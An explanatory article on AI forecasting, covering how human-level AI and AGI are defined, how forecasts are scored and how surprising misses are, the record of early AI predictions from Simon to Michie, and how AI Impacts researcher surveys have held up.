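# How surprising AI progress has been, and how far human-level AI can be predicted

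## What does it mean for AI progress to surprise forecasters?

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and when. People have attempted it since the 1950s. Some forecasters rely on their own judgment, and some answer surveys or enter tournaments. Others use trend extrapolation, which continues a measured series, such as test scores, at its past rate. The best-known forecasts are about when machines will match people across most cognitive work. Forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Some promised machines that were never built, and others thought machines were very unlikely to do things that they did soon afterwards. How surprising an error is depends on exactly what the forecaster predicted and how sure they were.

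### What people forecast

Human-level AI is a loose name for AI that matches people across most cognitive work, so researchers have coined more precise terms for surveys. Müller and Bostrom introduced "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in their 2016 survey, which is online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They wanted a term that respondents would not associate with any particular camp, and defined it as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most", since most professions are not the same as the professions most people work in.

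AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016, borrowed the term but defined it more strictly. The stated aim in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) was to capture what people mean by "human-level AI", though a machine that beats humans at everything is well beyond human level. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the strict wording for the 2023 survey, in which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so HLMI could arrive by this definition with hardly anyone out of work. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the basis of *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave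 part of its sample a less demanding definition, which requires machines that together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has even less of a fixed meaning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's, as measured by the kinds of tests psychologists give people. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a harder standard in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost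 of human labour. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the definition used by Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, is too strict because it includes robotics, but also too lax because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether a forecast of AGI has come true, if they define AGI differently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against several families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact verdicts may not hold up, but the wording of the definitions is enough to show that they conflict.

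Benchmarks avoid much of this. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to score AI systems, so a forecast of "80% by December" is easy to check. But it is hard to know what a score of 80% means outside the test. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, proposed a more tangible unit, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run an AI system on the same tasks. They then fit an S-shaped curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people take. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

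A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works, and the system's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over every job, because METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work and its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project.

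Forecasters also predict effects on the economy, such as the share of labour that machines will take over. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, points out that businesses often redesign work instead of automating it as it stood. If a restaurant owner changes the menu to suit machines, for example, it is hard to say what percentage of the old labour the restaurant has automated.

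### Three ways for a forecast to miss

A group's median forecast is the one with half the group's answers above it and half below. One person's median is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. Suppose that in 2024 Ana and Ben each forecast when a machine will first pass a certain professional exam. Ana's median is 2032, and she is 80% sure the year will be between 2026 and 2045. Ben's median is 2030, and his 80% range is only 2029 to 2032. A machine first passes the exam in 2028.

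Ana's median was four years late and Ben's was only two years late, so Ben's median was more accurate. But the result fell inside Ana's range and outside Ben's. If Ben split the remaining 20% evenly between the two sides of his range, he gave a 10% probability to anything before 2029. Most people use "surprise" to mean that a forecaster gave a low probability to what happened, as Ben did. This can result from a late median or a narrow range, and it can also happen on yes-or-no questions, which have no median.

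A forecaster whose median dates are repeatedly too late should move them earlier. If the forecaster's ranges are too narrow, they should be widened in both directions, and shifting everything earlier after one early result may make the forecasts worse.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Ben is well calibrated, about eight in ten of his 80% ranges will contain the answer, and about one in ten of the events he calls 10% likely will happen. Organisers of forecasting tournaments use such records to find superforecasters, people who have proven accurate, usually on geopolitical questions. Sempere doubts how far that skill carries over to long-range questions. Assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for events a few months off but may be a bad one over decades.

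### Scoring a forecast, and measuring surprise

The usual score goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. In its common modern form the Brier score is

(1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

where n is the number of questions, p is the forecast probability of "yes", and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. (Brier's own version also counted the squared gap for "no", which doubles every figure.)

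The surprise of an outcome, measured in bits, is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave that outcome. An outcome given 50% carries log₂(2) = 1 bit of surprise, the same as one toss of a fair coin. An outcome given 3% carries log₂(33.3), or about 5 bits, roughly the same as five heads in a row.

Here are both measures for one forecaster and three invented questions.

| Question, for the coming year | Forecast of "yes" | Outcome | Squared gap | Surprise (bits) |
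|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the top score on a maths benchmark pass 80%? | 70% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Will paid work for translators fall by a tenth? | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Will some model reach a 50% time horizon of ten hours? | 3% | Yes | 0.94 | 5.1 |
| Average | | | 0.36 | 2.0 |

The forecaster put more than 50% on the correct answer for two of the three questions, but still scored worse than someone who said 50% for all three. Nearly all of the penalty came from the time-horizon question. If no model had reached ten hours, the average score would have been about 0.04, which is excellent.

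Under this score, forecasters should expect to do worse if they exaggerate their confidence. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability q should expect to score 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q². This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21, and claiming certainty would raise it to 0.30. What counts as a good score depends on the questions. Brier gave an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Rain fell three times in the ten, and a forecaster who knew only that base rate (the frequency in comparable cases) and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

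The two measures differ most when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If an event happens, a forecast of 3% gets a Brier score of 0.94 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, which is almost the same. Measured in bits, the surprise is about 5 for the first forecast and 10 for the second, and it is infinite for a forecast of 0%. A few bits of surprise are not in themselves a sign of a bad forecast, since someone who says 50% expects one bit and gets exactly that whatever happens. Someone who says 3% expects about 0.2 bits on average, so 5 bits is far more surprise than they expected.

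### Why one miss proves little

When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 3% chance, about 3% of them happen in the long run. If the forecaster gives 3% to each of thirty unrelated events, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will happen. A critic who quotes only that forecast and leaves out the other twenty-nine hasn't shown that the forecaster made a mistake.

A single miss is still some evidence against a forecaster, and its strength depends on what the alternative forecast was. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 3% chance, another gave it 30%, and it happened. The second forecaster thought the event ten times as likely, so someone who had considered that forecaster a tenth as likely to be right would now consider the two about equally likely to be right.

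A run of misses is much stronger evidence than a single miss if the questions are independent. The chance that five or more out of ten independent 3% events happen is only a few in a million. But AI questions are usually related, because one better training method or one jump in spending on computers can raise scores in both mathematics and programming and lengthen time horizons. If ten events must all happen or all fail together, ten misses at 3% carry 5 bits of surprise in total, not 50. Real sets of questions fall between full independence and full dependence, so a count of misses overstates how many independent tests the forecaster has failed.

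Luck can also make forecasters look better than they are. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. In every quiet year, a forecaster who gives it no chance scores slightly better than one who says 2%. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, the overconfident forecaster, after leading for 49 years, ends with a total Brier score of 1.00 against the other's 0.98 (lower is better).

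### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Most forecasts of human-level AI cannot yet be resolved, that is, checked against what happened, because their dates are in the future. Suppose that in 2010 one forecaster gave HLMI a 60% chance of arriving by 2025 and another gave it a 50% chance by 2050. HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, did not arrive by 2025, so the squared gap between the first forecast and the outcome is 0.36, while the second forecast cannot be scored yet.

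Until human-level AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be proved wrong. A tally of expired predictions will therefore make forecasters look too optimistic, even if most of the predictions whose dates have not yet passed turn out to be too pessimistic. If human-level AI arrived, every prediction of a later date would be proved wrong at once.

Early percentiles help a little because they can be checked soon. Grace and colleagues found a combined forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. But if HLMI has not arrived by 2027, its absence will provide only 0.15 bits of information and almost no evidence about the 2047 forecast.

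Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a small panel of experts which questions the field should work on. The experts gave the highest importance rating, 4.62 out of 5, to the question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress using historical data or near-term progress. The paper has reservations about forecasting dates for HLMI because HLMI is an abstract and poorly defined target. According to the paper, good targets are well defined, can be resolved unambiguously, are likely to come up soon and give decision makers some useful information.

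Benchmark questions meet most of those conditions, but a forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be badly wrong about how those scores relate to human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute instead counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. That gives a definite answer, but forecasters then have to predict the panelists' opinions as well as the technology.

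### How questions create or hide surprise

The same forecasting error can go unnoticed or look large depending on the threshold in the question. Suppose the best system scores 40% on a benchmark, and a forecaster expects about 60% a year later, but the actual score is 85%. If the organisers had asked whether the score would pass 90%, and the forecaster had said 5%, the question would resolve "no" and the forecast would look very good. If they had asked about 80%, and the forecaster had said 8%, the result would carry 3.6 bits of surprise.

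A similar problem arises with forecasts of dates. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over 32 years gives each year about 3%, and will get 5 bits of surprise whichever of those years the event happens in. That surprise reflects the width of the forecast and isn't evidence of a mistake. It is fairer to compare the forecaster's probability for that year with another forecaster's.

Forecasting questions can also resolve misleadingly because the measurements they rely on are limited. METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It does not measure every model, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had affected its figures. A question on whether METR will report a 24-hour horizon by some date could therefore resolve "no" even though a system with that horizon exists, and a forecaster who had bet against fast progress would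 be scored as correct.

The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Grace and colleagues gave some respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for years. The year with a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. They also asked about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This sounds like nearly the same event as HLMI, but its 50% date was about 70 years later than for HLMI. They could not explain the gap, though the automation questions may have produced later dates because they first made people think through particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver. The same arrival date could therefore be later than one forecast and much earlier than the other.

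The conditions attached to a forecast are also easy to overlook. LEAP's median year for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. A forecaster who thinks that is 80% likely gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by the median year they name.

Even professionals can confuse a forecast of AI progress with a forecast of how a panel will judge that progress. A LEAP report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The question was actually what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains the difference. Someone may think rapid progress is 23% likely, and also think that the panel would declare it with 90% probability if it happened and 20% if it did not. They should then give a 36% chance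 that the panel declares it (0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2). The percentage of panelists who will choose "rapid" is a third quantity, and the best forecast of it depends on the scoring rule. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute that runs LEAP corrected its text but defended the format, saying that a direct question about "rapid" progress might leave everyone arguing in 2030 about which scenario had come true.

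## Were the first AI forecasters as wrong as their reputation?

Early AI researchers have a reputation for promising machines as intelligent as people within a decade or two and getting nowhere near it. The reputation rests on a handful of quotations from between 1957 and 1970, which writers often repeat without context. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount new forecasts. He found that some leading researchers were far too optimistic until about 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate what they said.

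### Simon on chess and on work

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in a speech to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having aesthetic value. He had prepared the speech with his colleague Allen Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). A chess player quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled laughing at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the speech rather than ten. The music forecast is harder to score because Simon didn't say which critics had to agree.

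Chess mattered to these researchers because many of them believed that the principles behind great chess would also explain all other intelligent behaviour. They were wrong about that too, since Deep Blue could only play chess, and a computer champion in 1967 would probably have been just as narrow. In the same speech, Simon said that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no date.

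Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, was that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". In the surrounding passage, he was working out which jobs people would still have in 1980. He expected them to keep the work at which machines had the smallest relative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI at all.

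Even in context, Simon's claim about the technology was badly wrong, because in 1980 no machine could do the work of a cook or a nurse. He wasn't predicting mass unemployment, as people who quote the sentence alone may assume. He was relying on the economic principle of comparative advantage, which explains who does which job when both parties could do either. But that principle is compatible with machines that can do everything, and Simon said outright that they would be technologically able to.

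### Good's moving dates

The mathematician and cryptographer I. J. Good published at least four forecasts in eleven years, so we can see how his expectations changed.

| Year | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 |
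| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far beyond any person in every intellectual activity | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years | 24 |

Good's central date moved fifteen years later in the eleven years between his first forecast and his last. Part of that shift may reflect a change of target, since an ultraintelligent machine is more than a useful artificial brain. But Good expected the machine he forecast in 1959 to set off an "explosion" in which machines took over all the problems of science, so the two targets were fairly close. All the forecast dates have passed, including 2004, the end of the 1970 range.

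Good's 1959 estimate was less bold than it looks. He thought it "odds on" that an artificial brain would be built within a century, which means only that he put the chance above 50%. Assuming it was, he expected it to take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. If 20 years was the median of that conditional estimate, he may have been giving little more than a one-in-four chance of an artificial brain by 1979.

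The reasoning behind the 1962 date was thin. Good supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the cost, and a baby Newton for slightly more. They could educate the baby Newton and have it design its own successor. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion, and offered the year "for what it is worth".

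### Minsky and the *Life* quotation

Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, was fairly careful in 1961, when he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016 without seeing it, but the "may" makes the statement almost impossible to refute. In 1967 he went much further and wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he was wrong, because in the mid-1990s computers were close to winning at chess but couldn't hold an ordinary conversation.

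The quotation people most often hold against Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. According to Raphael, Darrach also described watching the robot Shakey hurry from office to office, though nobody had demonstrated it to him.

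Other mistakes in the article make the denial easier to believe. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and told readers that Shakey could roam the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky's actual expectations in 1970 are uncertain. He later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take four to 400 years to build, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. The 1967 statement is much better evidence of his optimism, because he wrote it himself.

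### Who doubted them at the time

Simon and Minsky did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, described what the programs of the day could not do. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. (A Samsung phone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704.) He was ready to bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a human. Pierce replied that these were nice bets, but asked how long they would take to settle and whether he would live to see it.

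Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was on the same panel and held a view close to Pierce's. He accepted that a computer could in principle imitate any machine that someone could describe exactly, but pointed out that nobody could describe the brain that way. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single component had an easily described job. This is a fair description of the artificial neural networks that dominate AI now. Yet Shannon expected nothing spectacular from brain-like networks within "the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines getting smarter than people and taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came.

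The most thorough critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, that human expertise depends mostly on unconscious skills that nobody can write down as explicit rules. Most AI researchers of the time were trying to write such rules. Historians disagree about how well Dreyfus understood the field. Muehlhauser expected to side with those who call him misinformed, but after reading the report he decided that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Dreyfus as a case study and, according to Muehlhauser, also credits him with being right on many points. AI researchers rarely answered Dreyfus at the time, and when they did, they often misdescribed his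 arguments.

Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed with the methods of the day. Taken literally, those claims look wrong now, because modern AI runs on digital computers. Other critics made weaker arguments. In 1961, for example, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, ruled out machine intelligence, but he didn't explain why the same argument wouldn't rule out intelligent brains.

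The right side is easy to pick in hindsight, so Muehlhauser tried to guess what he would have believed in the 1960s. He thinks that if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. If he had studied it for more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't check this.

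McCarthy became far less definite. The roboticist Hans Moravec claimed that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1972 McCarthy thought that researchers still had to make some fundamental discoveries, and that success might take five years or 500. In 1977 he told a reporter that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. His range of five to 500 years reflected the uncertainty, but only arrival before 1977 or after 2472 would contradict it.

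### What 67 computer scientists expected in 1972

Unlike the famous forecasters, Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, asked a large number of his colleagues for their predictions. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They were asked, among other things, how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at adult human level. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found that Michie had also given the questionnaire to a small conference of researchers at Lake Como in June 1972. Michie wrote that nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting progress, so he could only record samples of opinion.

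Of those who answered, 27% expected human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years (figures are rounded). The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022, and no computer had the general intelligence of an adult by either date, so nearly six in ten respondents were wrong. The other 42% were right. Theirs was the most popular answer, but also the safest, because it had no end date.

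How wrong the middle group was depends on which year they had in mind. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that there seem to have been only five answers to choose from, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. A respondent who really meant 2022 may turn out to have been fairly accurate. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, their forecast will have been ten years too early over a span of sixty. Nobody can tell how many respondents meant 2022, and Michie apparently didn't ask respondents how confident they were.

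These computer scientists were no more optimistic than their successors. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, compares the survey with ten others made since 2005 and ranks them by how far ahead the median answer was. Michie's median of 50 years was the third furthest, while medians of 20 to 40 years were common in the later surveys. The comparison is rough because the answer options were coarse. Even so, judging the opinion of the time by Simon, Good and Minsky makes the field seem more optimistic than it was. Most early AI papers contain no timeline, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

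### From the first winter to expert systems

While Michie was collecting his answers, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill was reviewing AI for the Science Research Council, which funded much British university research and was getting more and more applications from AI researchers. After the council published Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), the British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. The US government had already cancelled its machine translation projects after an official committee found in 1966 that there was no immediate prospect of machines translating general scientific text.

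Historians disagree about how deep this first "AI winter" was. One of them, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, describes 1975 to 1985 as boom years. But the historians Muehlhauser read all seemed to agree that by the early or mid-1970s most AI researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be and become wary of promising it.

The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists to one narrow task. One system, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Governments joined in, and in 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers.

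Promoters oversold expert systems. Some imagined a program that pooled the knowledge of many medical specialists and diagnosed better than any doctor. But that claim falls far short of predicting human-level AI. Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed, but thinks the excitement was mainly about useful narrow products. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's, which had little to do with expert systems. The collection is incomplete, so there may well have been others.

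In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers at a panel coined the term "AI winter" to warn of what would happen if expectations got too high. Even Minsky argued that year that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

### The collected predictions

The idea that human-level AI is always about twenty years away owes much to Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had gathered from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually the date the person gave or the middle of their range. This took some judgement. Under the midpoint rule, "in about 100 years"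 and "within about 100 years" can give dates 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala reported four main results:

- The predictions disagreed wildly, and gaps of fifty years were common.
- Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.
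- The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread over a similar range of distances to the rest, which suggested to them that newer predictions might suffer from the same errors.
- People did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of 55 predictions where they could estimate the person's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

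The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and exactly 62 entries were labelled "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. Several people, including Good and Moravec, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. In Sotala (2016), a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding with Armstrong about how he had coded the data.

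Armstrong then redid the analysis with people sorted by what they actually worked on.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were much more optimistic than other AI researchers, so the groups do differ. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but thought every group except "everyone else" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years off. The data therefore still support a weaker form of the clustering, but not the claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable.

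AI Impacts showed that the argument from failed predictions has a different flaw. Short forecasts fail sooner, so they should be over-represented among the failures. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed, and half of those six are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. If the failures instead look just like the whole collection, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

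Muehlhauser's more basic objection was that the predictions came from too few kinds of people. He used a version of the database that AI Impacts had cut to 65 entries by removing duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable items. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These three groups account for about 70% of the entries. MIRI had paid for the search, one of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, and most of Kruel's interviews were on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created. People with different connections, such as in the machine-learning community, might have found quite different predictions.

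### Has AI always been overhyped?

People who volunteer predictions are also likely to be more excited about AI than those who wait to be asked. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares the public statements with surveys of similar people, who gave dates roughly a decade later. The early statements were more optimistic than the collection as a whole. All six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median for the full collection, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. A few prominent people in the 1950s and 1960s were plainly overconfident, but most of their colleagues left no forecast, and respondents to the one survey from the period were much more cautious.

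A critic can still object that the predicted date keeps receding. The statements in the collection from before and after 2000 do give similar numbers of years to go, and AI Impacts counts that as some evidence that people weren't learning much from events. But it doesn't prove they were mistaken. Someone who thinks there is a 3.4% chance of human-level AI in any given year, whatever has happened so far, will say every year that there is a 50% chance within the next 20 years. They would have given about a 9% chance to the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 passing without it. That is 3.5 bits of surprise, enough to suspect that 3.4% was too high but not enough to rule it out.

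There was one clear episode, between 1956 and about 1973, in which leading researchers gave dates for human-level AI that proved far too early. Most of the field then stopped giving dates, and the hype of the 1980s was not about human-level AI. The claim that AI has always been overhyped is therefore too strong, at least on that subject. The episode is a good reason to distrust a confident date from an enthusiastic pioneer, but not to assume that any later forecast must be too early, particularly since 42% of the people Michie asked in 1972 gave forecasts that were not too early.

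## How have surveys of AI researchers held up?

Michie's 1972 questionnaire was run only once, but AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Enough time has passed to check some of the 2016 survey's forecasts about particular tasks. On average those forecasts were about right, but only because tasks achieved earlier than predicted offset tasks achieved later. The date by which researchers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving has moved 19 years earlier since 2016, and changing the wording of the question can still shift their answer by half a century.

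### Who answers, and how the answers become one date

AI Impacts sends its surveys to every author it can reach who published at certain leading venues in a given year, so nobody has to decide who counts as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI |
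|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey results. AI Impacts published those results in September 2026, more than 18 months after the researchers answered.

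A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that respondents received about $50. Of the people who answered any question, 95% finished the survey. Even so, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The 2024 sample probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If the missing staff share their employers' public optimism, their absence also makes the survey's date too late.

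To get one date from thousands of answers, the researchers collect three points from each person, either the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI or the probabilities for three fixed periods. They fit a smooth curve through each person's points to get that person's probability for every year, then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

The combined date can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 80%, 50% and 5%. The middle person's 50% date is 2045, but the average probability for that year is only 45%, so the combined date is later. This is partly why the 2016 survey has two headline dates, 2056 (the median among people who named a year) and 2061 (from the averaged curves). Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting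 and the averaging depend on judgement calls.

### How the 2016 milestones turned out

The 2016 respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as writing Python code and folding laundry. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked which of these tasks AI had done by February 2023. The survey had asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a well-funded laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore allowed a year for someone to try, and compared what AI had publicly done 6.5 years after the survey with what respondents had expected to be feasible after 5.5 years.

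Levermore judged that AI had done ten of the tasks, though he thought the right number could be anywhere from seven to fifteen. The median forecasts implied about nine.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score for the forecasts. Respondents had given only three points for each task, so he rounded the probability down to the last point reached. For writing good Python code, the medians were a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, which he scored as a 10% forecast. AI could write good Python by 2023, so the squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.81. If the probability had instead risen steadily between the two points, it would have been about 24% after 5.5 years, and the squared gap would have been 0.58. He thought the rounding was unfair to the experts, though another shortcut partly offset it.

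Two copies of his post are online, both dated 1 March 2023. One gives a score of 0.21 and the other 0.19, and neither explains the difference. The first includes a table of every forecast and outcome, and applying his scoring rule to it gives 0.2125, so 0.21 is better supported, whichever copy is more recent. Both scores are better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%.

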